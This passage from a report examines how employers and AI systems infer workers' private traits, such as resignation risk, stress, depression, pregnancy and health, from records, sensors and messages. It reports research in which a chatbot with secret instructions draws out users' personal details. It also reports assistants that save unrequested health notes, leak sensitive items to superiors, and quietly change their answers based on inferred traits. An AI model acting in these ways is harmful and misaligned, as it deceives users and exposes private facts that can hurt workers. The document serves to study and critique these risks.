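Anti-discrimination laws commonly cover pregnancy and disability, but rarely a suspected wish to resign. Workers still have good reason to hide that they want to leave, since they may need their salary until they have signed a new contract.

The score can also reflect facts that the law does protect. Absence, shorter hours and a stalled promotion may be signs that someone is losing interest in a job, but they are also proxies for pregnancy, chronic illness and disability. The woman in the finance department who kept her mornings free and turned down her usual conference could easily get a high score. Her manager might then give her less important work, in effect because she is pregnant, without knowing that she is. Srivastava and colleagues found that women at the technology firm quit at almost twice the rate of comparable men. A model trained on that firm's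 records could learn to give women higher scores. Even if the analyst removed the column for sex, the model might still do so by using career breaks or part-time hours.

A wrong prediction that someone will resign can still reveal something private. George LaRocque, an analyst of personnel technology, gave SHRM the example of someone who moves in with a relative during a difficult period, which adds half an hour to their commute. A model that treats long commutes as a warning sign would raise that person's score even if they had no plan to resign, and the increase would reflect their personal difficulties.

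A manager who sees a score may also cause the resignation it predicts. "A manager can never un-know that information," Poitevin said. Another analyst, Ben Eubanks, warned that managers might not offer training to someone they expect to leave, even though opportunities to grow are a major reason people stay. LaRocque thought an awkward conversation about a score could drive out a worker who would otherwise have stayed. Through its program, IBM urged managers to offer raises, recognition or promotions to flagged workers with rare skills, but low performers did not necessarily get the same response.

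If managers drive flagged workers to quit, the system will look more accurate. Suppose it flags 100 people, 20 of whom would have resigned anyway. If managers give the other 80 duller work and 10 of them quit, the share of correct flags rises from 20% to 30%. When the analyst retrains the model, the data will include those 10 as further examples of workers who resign. If a raise persuades a flagged worker to stay, the system will look less accurate, because her flag counts as a mistake. The analysts did not say how often managers cause resignations, and an employer could measure this only by hiding some scores from managers and comparing the results.

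### Keeping staff without naming them

Gartner's Brian Kropp told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that replacing someone costs about half that person's salary. Workers also gain if their employer fixes poor pay or an excessive workload before they start looking elsewhere. IBM's personnel chief, Diane Gherson, described a software engineer the system had flagged. Three women from the same university program had risen faster at IBM than she had, and her manager did not know she was comparing herself with them. IBM gave her mentoring and more challenging assignments, and she stayed.

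IBM could have found that problem by checking whether people with similar qualifications and experience advance at similar rates. This check would also help engineers who would have tolerated slow promotion and so never appeared on a list of people likely to quit. HP's analysis similarly found that promotions were associated with a lower risk of quitting across the company, but in the team that handled salespeople's pay, those with more promotions were more likely to quit unless their pay had also risen significantly. HP could respond by giving a significant raise with each promotion, without scoring anyone.

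Employers can also use totals to forecast how many people they need to hire, or to find departments where turnover is rising. Poitevin and LaRocque recommended reporting the risk only for groups. LaRocque argued that a manager who knows only that some people on the team are at risk of leaving may rethink how they manage everyone. The groups have to be large, for the same reasons as in Castlight's reports.

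An individual score is most useful when an employer wants to make an offer to one person, but even then the employer could ask instead. Tim Mulligan, personnel chief at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, told SHRM in 2021 that the institute surveyed its staff and did not plan to use AI to find out who wanted to quit. Employees "flat-out said" they would leave if they had to come back to the office, and the institute adopted a mix of remote and office work.

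## Estimating mood and mental health from sensors, voice and messages

An employer can ask staff whether they want to work from home, as the Allen Institute did, but fewer of them will answer honestly about stress or depression. Passive sensing estimates a person's state without asking them, using data collected by devices, such as phone, wearable or computer activity.

Such a system may detect an expression, an emotion or a disorder. An expression, such as a smile at a customer, lasts seconds and may be part of the job. An emotion is what the worker feels, and other people learn about it mainly by asking. Depression is a disorder, which a clinician diagnoses from several symptoms that have lasted at least two weeks. A cashier can smile while angry, and a person can feel miserable all afternoon without being depressed. *The prospect of ‘fully functional’ ERTs*, a thesis chapter on emotion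 recognition technology, opens with an OpenAI event in May 2024 at which a researcher asked ChatGPT to read his face. ChatGPT replied that he looked "happy and cheerful with a big smile" and seemed to be in a great mood, although only the smile was visible on camera and the mood was an inference.

### The Tesserae project

Much of the evidence on office workers comes from one US study, the Tesserae project. *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, a review of research with phones and wearables, found only four studies of employees, three of which used Tesserae data.

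*The Tesserae Project* (Mattingly, Gregg and colleagues, 2019) enrolled 757 information workers, including consultants, engineers and managers, and planned to follow them for a year. Participants first spent up to an hour on questionnaires about their personality, mood, anxiety, health and job performance, then answered a short daily survey for 56 days. A Garmin wristband recorded their heart rate, movement and sleep, and a phone app logged their location and how often they unlocked the screen. Small Bluetooth transmitters at home, in the office and in their bags showed when they were at their desks and how long their breaks lasted. The researchers also collected participants' Facebook and LinkedIn data.

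Most participants could earn up to $750, but only if they supplied data at least 80% of the time. They agreed to each kind of data separately, after receiving an eight-page description of what each device captured. About 5% had dropped out by the time Mattingly and colleagues wrote their paper. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for part of the project. Few employers could get such complete data, or the questionnaire answers needed to train a model on it, so Tesserae shows what sensors can do under favorable conditions.

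### How well the sensors predicted traits

In *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being*, Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the sensor and Facebook data to predict 19 traits. They trained their models on data from 554 of the participants and compared the models with a baseline that predicted the average score for everyone. The models' errors were about half as large as the baseline's.

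The researchers had set the other participants aside so that the models could be tested on new people. The MITRE Corporation, an outside research organization, ran the tests and measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts everyone in the right order and 0 if its order is no better than chance. The last column of the table shows the equivalent share of pairs of people that the model would order correctly, ignoring ties.

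| Trait | Error with sensors | Error of baseline | Rank correlation in new people | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use | 30.6% | 70.4% | 0.37 | 69% |
| Physical activity | 30.8% | 68.9% | 0.37 | 69% |
| Sleep quality | 13.4% | 27.3% | 0.20 | 60% |
| Positive mood | 6.6% | 13.5% | 0.16 | 58% |
| Anxiety | 10.1% | 19.9% | 0.14 | 57% |
| Negative mood | 11.4% | 22.2% | 0.01 | 51% |
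| Neuroticism | 12.6% | 26.0% | 0.00 | 50% |

The errors and the rank correlations are hard to reconcile, because a model that cannot tell which of two people is more neurotic should not be able to halve the error of guessing the average. The two sets of errors may have been calculated with different formulas. Researchers calculate this type of percentage error in two ways, one of which gives figures twice as large as the other. The baseline's error was 1.8 to 2.3 times the sensor models' error for each of the 19 traits, and its 195.6% error for tobacco use is possible only on the larger scale. If the sensor models' errors are on the smaller scale, the models barely improved on guessing the average. This explanation is a conjecture, but the rank correlations are weak either way.

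A manager who used these models to decide which of two employees was more anxious would be wrong 43% of the time. The models did better on physical habits, perhaps because a wristband measures movement and sleep fairly directly. Those habits include drinking, which many workers would especially want to hide from an employer.

### Stress in the laboratory and at work

Wearables commonly estimate stress from heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. It tends to fall when people do stressful laboratory tasks such as mental arithmetic. Martinez, Grover and colleagues (2022), in *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress*, tested whether this link holds in ordinary life, using 14,695 daily reports from 657 Tesserae participants. On average, heart rate variability explained about 1% of the variation in the stress that people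 reported. It explained the most, 2.2%, when measured over the whole working day.

About a year later, the researchers asked 327 of the same people when the most stressful part of their day had been. Heart data from that period alone predicted stress less well than data from the whole working day. Stress at work may come from a problem that lasts for months and hardly affects the pulse from hour to hour, unlike a sudden, isolated stressor in a laboratory. Wrist sensors also pick up noise when the arm moves.

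Smaller studies have reported much better results. *Machine learning-based detection of workplace stress using wearable and multimodal data* (Pareja Bernal, Ben Souissi and Golz, 2026) reviewed about 20 of them and found accuracies from 58% to 99%, many from small samples. One model was 85% accurate but scored only 58% on F1, a measure that combines the share of stressed cases a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. This gap is another example of the base-rate problem. High stress can be rare, and in Tesserae fewer than 5% of the daily reports mentioned "a lot" of stress or more.

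In *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings*, Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2025) tested Fitbit's newer algorithm on 45 people in a laboratory and 87 in daily life. With all its sensors, the algorithm predicted perceived stress with 85% accuracy. The same caution applies to this figure, because how impressive it is depends on how often the 87 people felt stressed.

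The same signal can also mean different things in different groups. In the employee studies that *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression* covers, moving around less was associated with better mood and performance, unlike in students and other adults. A model trained on students could therefore misjudge the mood of an office worker who spent a good day at her desk. Training on several groups may help, as Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* when they combined data from different phone studies. Another option is to train a separate model for each person. In *Measuring affective state*, personal models predicted feelings better than models tested on people outside their training data, but their correlations with people's reported feelings were only 0.28 and 0.36. A personal model also requires the worker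 to keep reporting how she feels, at least at first.

### When the body and the worker disagree

Vedant Das Swain, Mattingly and colleagues investigated one reason for these weak results in a 2022 paper, *Semantic Gap in Predicting Mental Wellbeing through Passive Sensing*. To train a model, researchers need a measure to treat as the true answer for each person, which can come from a questionnaire or from the body. The choice affects which data work best, as *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (2023) also notes. In the 2022 study, psychological signals such as people's language better predicted the stress they reported, while behavioral signals such as sleep better predicted bodily arousal. Combining the two kinds of signal improved both predictions.

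A system can measure a worker's pulse correctly and still misjudge how she feels. *Stress appraisal in the workplace and its associations with productivity and mood* (Awada, Becerik Gerber and colleagues, 2024) separates arousal from appraisal, which is whether a person sees a situation as a threat or as a challenge. A saleswoman excited about closing a deal and a colleague afraid of losing one may have similar heart rates, though only the colleague needs help.

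If a wristband indicates stress and the worker says she is fine, she may be hiding something, as her employer might suspect, particularly if a manager is asking. But the wristband does not measure her own judgment of whether her workload is bearable, which is what an employer asking about workload wants to know. *Facilitators of and Barriers to Teachers’ Engagement With Consumer Technologies*, a study of stress-management tools, warns that stress detection can itself cause stress.

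### Typing, voice and wording

Stress may change how fast people type, how often they pause and how they move the mouse, and an employer can record all of this without wristbands. *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior Assessment Field Studies* reports that earlier research took place mostly in laboratories or on uniform tasks such as student exams. It describes pilots in real offices that lasted two to five months, first with 38 workers and then with 19. Office work varies much more than an exam, and a long pause may mean distress, a phone call or a difficult paragraph. In the review by Pareja Bernal and colleagues, a system that combined heart, mouse and keyboard data reached an F1 of 63%. *Unobtrusive Sensing at Home Towards Healthcare 5.0* describes heart-rate and sweat sensors built into an ordinary computer mouse, and earbuds that measure the pulse.

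Depression can alter the voice. *Exploring Acoustic Correlates of Depression and Preliminary Screening Models* lists increases in jitter and shimmer (tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next) and changes in the rhythm and melody of speech. One of the largest tests is *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression* (Mazur and colleagues, 2025), which used at least 25 seconds of speech from each of 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada. The study compared the tool's results with the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about symptoms over the past two weeks. Among 4,456 people whose recordings were not used in training, the tool detected 71.3% of those who scored as depressed and correctly classified 73.5% of the rest as not depressed.

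Those rates may be good enough for a clinic that follows up each result with a conversation. In a company of 1,000 where 100 people are depressed, the tool would correctly flag about 71 of them, miss 29, and wrongly flag about 239 others, so 77% of the people flagged would not be depressed.

Other researchers have studied speech that is closer to everyday talk. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, evaluated a model that uses the sound and content of people's speech, in a US organization that insures and treats patients. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, published in January 2026, analyzed recordings of Brazilians describing their past week or counting to ten. It reports accuracy comparable to the PHQ-9's, though its sample was not very diverse.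 Neither study tested people talking to colleagues or customers, but researchers can collect data on such speech. In *TILES-2018, a longitudinal physiologic and behavioral data set of hospital workers*, 212 staff took part in a study that recorded features of their speech on the job.

The best-known study of text is *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2018). It used the Facebook posts of 683 emergency-department patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression in their records. The model used only posts from before the diagnosis. Signs of depression included words about sadness, loneliness and hostility, and frequent self-reference. The AUC was 0.69, so given one patient with depression and one without, the model would give the wrong patient the higher risk score about 31% of the time. When the model used only posts from the six months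 before the diagnosis, the AUC rose to 0.72.

People write to their managers more carefully than they post on Facebook, so work messages would probably give a model less evidence of mood. Vendors are already interested in these messages, and *Human Resources Director* reports that AI can now detect emotion as well as intent in workplace chat. Employers could be open about this monitoring, as Granger of Qualtrics recommends, but a worker who knows that software checks her messages for signs of low mood may write more cheerfully.

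### Whether a face shows what a person feels

Software that reads emotions from faces usually assumes that each emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged this assumption in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. For a scowl to be good evidence of anger, angry people must usually scowl and people who are not angry must rarely scowl, across cultures and situations. The review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures and even between people in the same situation. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

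People in the United States scowl only about 35% of the time when they are angry, according to Tokenfeed's *The algorithm wants to know if you seem happy enough*, a summary of Ellen Cushing's reporting for The Atlantic. Suppose a camera observes a worker at 1,000 moments, and she is angry at 40 of them and scowls at 5% of the others. Software that detects every scowl and labels it anger would catch 14 angry moments and miss 26. It would also report anger 48 times when she wasn't angry, so 77% of its reports would be wrong.

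Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They argued that most of the debate concerned six "basic" emotions, each with one standard facial expression, and that this scheme's failure does not show that faces are uninformative. By their account, people recognize dozens of emotions from blends of facial, vocal and bodily signals, and researchers need large statistical models to map them.

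The two sides partly agree, since Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry some information. The reply offers little support for a product that labels a webcam image "angry", because the richer approach depends on voice, body and context. The Emotional AI Lab, a research group, calls the effectiveness of reading emotions from faces highly debatable, especially when it relies on the six basic emotions.

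Mood can also be harder to infer from faces at work, because many employees manage their expressions as part of the job. A few years ago, the shared-office company WeWork developed a prototype for tracking people's moods with cameras. An uncomfortable smile was enough to get a high score, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026).

### What workers say they would accept

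Das Swain later asked information workers what they thought of passive sensing. Georgia Tech's *Examining the Boundaries of Using AI 'Sensing' to Understand Office Workers' Performance* reports that they disagreed about which data were appropriate. Some thought a machine should not sense things they would not tell their supervisor. Others said they already knew what they did at work and would rather learn how their sleep or commute affected it. The workers often accepted monitoring on a work device but found work apps on a personal device harder to accept.

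The workers agreed more about who should see the results. They wanted time to change something or explain it before anyone else saw a prediction. For example, a father on leave could point out that his deadlines needed to move. Das Swain said the data should reach someone else "only at a later point, if at all". Cisco, which sells workplace technology, paid for part of the study.

Workers are warier when the employer gets the results. Trust for London's *Data on our minds* reports that in surveys workers see emotion monitoring as bad for their health, safety and well-being, although employers often introduce it to reduce stress. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* describes interviews with 14 US job seekers whose job interviews had used such software. They worried that women would be expected to smile more, that companies would sell or leak the results, and that candidates would have to display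 emotions unnaturally. The sample is too small to show how common these worries are. But if candidates do put on emotions for the software, it would measure how well they perform, which is also a reason to doubt its results.

A wellbeing tool could meet most of these objections by keeping its estimates on the worker's own device. It could suggest a break when she seems more stressed than usual, and she could ignore the suggestion if the estimate was wrong.

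### Patents and products

Companies have often proposed giving the results to employers. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) analyzed patent applications for such systems. The applicants promised to support employees' well-being and safety, but also to help employers decide whom to promote or fire. Boyd and Andalibi warn that the technology's failures can be invisible, so a worker might lose a promotion because of a misread expression and never find out.

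Large technology companies have filed similar patents. The Irish Times mentions one from Microsoft for recording body language and expressions in meetings, and others from Amazon and Nvidia for inferring emotions from sound. A Meta patent covers a device that records and transcribes what someone says and analyzes their tone, pace, pauses and breathing (MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026)). Most patents never become products, so these show ideas the companies have considered but may not plan to sell.

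The insurer MetLife already monitors its call-center agents' tone of voice, according to Tokenfeed, and The Irish Times reports that a California start-up, Imentiv AI, offers to read emotions from job candidates' faces and voices. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in employees' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you" and warns them when a soda fountain is running low (KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026)). Counting polite words is much easier than detecting a mood, and a manager can check the count against a recording. The manager would be guessing about emotion only if they took a missing "thank you" as a sign that the cashier was unhappy.

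The EU bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, but the United States has no nationwide equivalent. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told The Irish Times that cameras tracking expressions could be useful as long as employers did not use them for "negative feedback". That would be hard to guarantee if managers could see the results.

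## What language models infer from ordinary text

Most of the systems above estimate only one kind of trait, and their makers first had to collect examples of it. Hewlett-Packard's analysts needed two years of records showing who had quit, and the researchers who predicted depression from Facebook posts needed patients with a diagnosis on file.

A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, needs no such preparation. Anyone with a worker's messages can paste them into one and ask whether she seems ill, and then whether she seems to be looking for another job. The answers come without an error rate, as do the models' guesses about resignations.

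### Attribute inference, defined and tested

Attribute inference means estimating a personal characteristic from data that does not state it. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave the first formal account of how someone could do this with a language model. The attacker has a set of pairs (u, t), where u is a person and t is text that the person wrote. For an attribute a, such as age, uᵃ is the person's true value, such as 47. The attacker puts t into a prompt P(t), and the model M returns a list of guesses:

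M(P(t)) = {(a₁, v₁), (a₂, v₂), …, (aₖ, vₖ)}

A guess about a person's attribute is correct if it matches the true value. Accuracy is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of person-attribute pairs for which the researchers know the true value. The prompt puts the same words around every text and adds nothing about the person, so the model can use only the text and its general knowledge. The texts can come from anywhere, and Staab and colleagues mention a company's internal communications as one possible source.

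Researchers tested how well nine language models could infer people's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status from 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. In one illustration, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 deduces that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three was correct 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

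The researchers read the profiles and labeled them by hand to get the true values, which took about 112 hours. They estimate that the models needed 1/240 of the time (less than half an hour) and 1/100 of the money. A manager could always read one worker's emails closely, but few employers could afford to do that for everyone.

The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about people whose comments revealed something about them. The labelers worked from the same comments, though they could also see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases. They kept only the labels they were fairly sure of, so the figure does not measure how often the model would be right about people who had revealed less. None of the eight attributes concerned health.

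In a second experiment, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out a user's age, sex and place of residence. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts, but the chatbot still guessed 59.2% of them correctly.

Privacy researchers have paid little attention to such risks. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and found that fewer than 8% dealt with attribute inference, leaks by AI agents or the gathering of scattered public facts about a person.

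### Longer histories, health and mood

Later studies used real conversations with chatbots and checked the guesses against what people reported about themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The study removed messages in which people openly described themselves, then used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to infer each person's country (F1 of 86%), gender (76%) and age group (51%). The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

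The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to associate technical topics with men, and it misclassified half of the women as men. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A similar model in an engineering firm might make the same mistakes, because much of the writing there is technical.

A single conversation gives a model less information. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the model Kimi assigned traits to the users in 7,481 real conversations. It did better than always guessing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency.

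Health is harder to study because researchers seldom have both a person's chats and the medical facts. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating conversations. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat about feeling low, with instructions to treat personal information as private. A separate model read only the chat and could infer 33% to 41% of the 21 attributes in a profile, which included depression severity, medication and occupation. When it made a guess, its first guess was correct 76.5% of the time. All but one of the 240 chats exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

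That last result is less surprising given that the people in the chats were seeking emotional support. A model given a profile may also give more hints than a real person would. It is more worrying that longer chats exposed no more than short ones, and that the most distressed users exposed no more than the others.

Results from real people are much weaker. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the histories of 766 people with their answers to the PHQ-8, a shorter version of the PHQ-9. About 25% of them had at least moderate symptoms of depression. The best model had an AUC of 0.59, and 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, so a flagged person was only about a third more likely than average to have them. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that this was too weak for screening. But their model was a logistic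 regression on categories of words, and they did not test whether a language model reading the conversations would do better.

None of the language-model studies cited here used real workplace data. The models' accuracy in an office could be lower, because people write more guardedly at work, or higher, because an assistant can also see calendars and files. Workers would have trouble judging the risk. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short texts and asked which traits a model could infer from them. The participants did only slightly better than chance.

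### How an assistant gathers the evidence

When a worker gives an AI assistant a task, it can search her email, chats, calendar and files without anyone pasting in messages, and copy the relevant passages into the text that the model reads. This process, called retrieval, can bring together remarks that she made months apart to different people, even if the assistant discards the passages afterward. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that some recent systems also use observations of what a person does on a computer to guess their goals and next actions.

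Many assistants also store information about the user between conversations. Some save short notes and add them to later conversations, while others write a summary of each session. Either method can turn a passing remark into a lasting description of the user. Suppose a worker writes, "Can you move my nine o'clock? Slept badly, stomach's awful again." The assistant might save the note "User has recurring stomach problems and poor sleep." The note omits that this was one bad morning, and a program that reads it a year later may treat it as current.

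Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users. The users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of the notes. Health information appeared in the notes of 35% of the users, although OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information unless asked. About half of the notes described something psychological, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found in a larger sample that users had asked for about 5% of the notes. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed requests that were worded differently.

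Zaman and Hoque also give examples of ChatGPT's memory recording temporary symptoms as lasting facts, such as a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They changed some details to protect the users. The examples are too few to show how common the problem is, and they come from an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since announced a version that combines information from many conversations in the background.

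Stored guesses can also accumulate. In a small test in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models started with three facts about a fictional person and updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Some profiles grew to more than 120 inferred attributes. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for the first time. The test used only two fictional people, and the growth is unsurprising because the instructions told the models to keep earlier attributes. But the paper found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later remark contradicted it.

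Memory also changes what people reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes from US census data, including disability and health insurance. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant that either could or could not consult its memory. By the later sessions, the records from assistants that could consult their memory revealed more about the users, even though the researchers kept the same kind of record for both groups.

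The difference came from the conversations. If a user mentions changing shifts, an assistant with memory may assume in a later session that he still works shifts. If he confirms this and adds a detail, the detail also goes into the record. More than a third of the responses from assistants with memory carried forward something from an earlier session. Users often did not correct wrong assumptions, which could then enter the record as facts.

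Refusing to answer still gave the model information about the simulated users. Those with a disability declined to discuss disability 12 percentage points more often than those without one, and after a refusal the model's next guess shifted toward disability. In a pilot with eight real people, the assistant inferred more new attributes about each of them when its memory was on. Memory also made the assistants more helpful, which is why an employer would want it.

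### Four dull records and two explanations

In an invented example, an assistant has access to four records about a man in a purchasing department. None mentions his health, but together they suggest that he has type 1 diabetes. The same records would also fit an amateur boxer who has to stay within a weight class.

| Record | If he has diabetes | If he boxes |
|---|---|---|
| He asks whether the office fridge stays on over the weekend | He keeps insulin in it | He keeps prepared meals in it |
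| He blocks out 15 minutes before lunch every day | He checks his blood sugar and injects insulin | He eats at fixed times |
| He asks for the menu before a training day | He counts carbohydrates | He counts calories |
| He takes a Friday morning off every three months | He sees a specialist | He travels to a competition |

Suppose that 50 of a company's 10,000 staff have type 1 diabetes, and that each of these four records exists for 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. If the records are independent within each group, about 6.5 of the people with diabetes (50 × 0.6⁴) and about one of the others (9,950 × 0.1⁴) have all four. Someone with all four would have an 87% chance of having diabetes.

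But the records are not independent, because a single habit can produce all of them. If 100 of the staff follow a strict diet for a sport, and each record is as common among them as among people with diabetes, about 13 of them will also have all four records. The chance that the man has diabetes then falls to 32%, which is still more than 60 times the rate among all staff. A manager who asks a model whether he might be ill probably won't be told that a sports diet could also explain the records.

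### Traits a model represents but does not mention

A model may use an inference about someone without including it in its output. To look for such inferences, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a trait from those numbers. The probe is often a logistic regression like the one behind a resignation score, but its inputs are activations instead of facts such as pay and absences.

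In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on an open model, Llama-2-Chat-13B, using invented conversations. The probes identified the user's age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its activations toward those for a user of low social class, it said there were no direct flights.

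The probes' accuracy may reflect the wording of the conversations rather than a conclusion the model had drawn about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, with no language model, reached 98% accuracy for age, the same as the probe, and 92% for gender, against the probe's 94%. This result does not rule out that the model had drawn such a conclusion.

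The Hawaii experiment is better evidence, because the answer changed while the question stayed the same. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did something similar with newer models, using a mix of real conversations and adversarial prompts (requests designed to get around a model's safeguards). They compressed a model's activations into 128 numbers that captured its guesses about the user, changed those numbers and put them back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, while random changes of the same size changed 13%. But the method also changed 37% of the answers about traits the researchers were not trying to alter. They tested three small models, and none of the traits concerned health.

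Other studies have found such guesses in models' answers. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), two models' answers sometimes showed that they had retained a user's age without mentioning it. Holmov and colleagues also cite research in which leading models changed their behavior based on who they inferred the user was, but rarely said so.

An assistant that never mentions a worker's health may still have inferred an illness and let that affect its advice. But its silence is not evidence that it made such an inference, and detecting a trait with a probe does not show that the trait affected any particular answer.

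A more direct test is to change the records and see whether the answer changes. In the finance department, someone could ask the assistant many times who should run the September project, then repeat the question after removing the monthly appointments and the search about parental pay. If the woman's name came up more often the second time, those records had been counting against her, whether or not the assistant mentioned pregnancy. The test would not show exactly why, since the appointments might have counted against her only because they left her fewer free mornings. If nothing changed, that would be reassuring only about this question.

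### Leaks to the wrong recipient

An assistant that writes messages for a worker can also reveal the information it holds to other people. Researchers who test for this often rely on contextual integrity, the view that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was shared. For example, a worker can properly tell the personnel department about a medical appointment but not want it to appear in a project update.

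Fu, Qin and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built 125 fictional office tasks for *CI-Work* (2026). In each one, an assistant searches simulated emails, chats and calendars, then writes to someone. It typically finds four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not see. The table shows how often four of the nine models tested leaked at least one sensitive item, and how many of the needed items they included.

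| Model | Leaked something | Leaked to a superior | Leaked to a subordinate | Needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 21% | 12% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 28% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 36% | 24% | 93% |
| Grok-3 | 51% | 64% | 32% | 95% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. All four models leaked more often to superiors, who can do the most with a private fact about a worker. The sensitive items also included business secrets such as negotiating positions, so these rates do not cover health information alone. Newer models may do better. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which describes a similar test of agents that operate a computer, warns that its scenarios are deliberately difficult and that its leak rates do not estimate real-world harm.

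An assistant can also reveal a sensitive trait without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) tested this with fictional users whose stored records pointed to one of ten sensitive traits, including pregnancy, diabetes and financial distress. The assistant answered routine messages, such as one about a company dinner or a conference hotel. Another model read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted from its success rate the rate at which it named the trait when the assistant had no sensitive records.

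When told to share only the personal details that the recipient needed, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the trait, but the guesser still identified it in 25% of cases. The figure was about 16% for Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. In some replies, the assistant asked for fully cooked food and non-alcoholic drinks, or for an aisle seat near a restroom, which suggested pregnancy. Removing the names of the conditions from the stored records hardly changed the rate for GPT-6.1-Sol, so the assistant could reveal a condition such as diabetes without seeing its name.

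In these rates, a case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait. The guesser was also told to look for private facts, which a busy colleague might not do. But a colleague who knows the sender may need fewer clues. Most of the clues came from the assistant trying to be helpful, such as by requesting a fridge for medication when nobody had asked about the user's needs. Huang and colleagues point out that it could have asked whether the room had a fridge without mentioning the medication.

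## Attempts to prevent the inference, and where they fail

Researchers have tried to block such inferences at almost every step between a worker's records and a manager's decision. They have removed clues from the data, altered the model, instructed it not to mention certain traits and restricted who can use it. These measures have different aims, and vendors often don't make clear which one they are promising to achieve.

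### Forming, stating and acting on an inference

A company that promises its assistant "does not infer pregnancy" could mean three things. The model might compute nothing that distinguishes pregnant workers from others. It might infer pregnancy but never state it. Or it might never act on the inference, so that a worker gets the same projects whether or not her records suggest a pregnancy. The assistant in the finance department never mentioned pregnancy, but it still left the woman off the list of project leaders.

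An outsider can test what an assistant reveals by checking what its answers state and what they imply. To test whether it acts on an inference, the tester has to run it with and without the suggestive records and compare the results. No outside test can show that a model has not formed an inference, because the inference may not have affected any answer the tester saw. Access to the model's activations helps only partly, because a better classifier might find a trait that the first one missed.

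### Deleting the sensitive field

The simplest measure is to delete the field that records the trait, such as a pregnancy flag in a personnel file. A manager can then no longer look it up, but a system can still estimate it from the remaining fields. *QuanText* (2026) describes the same weakness in artificial data sets, where an earlier method disguised a sensitive property of the data but an attacker could recover it from correlated attributes.

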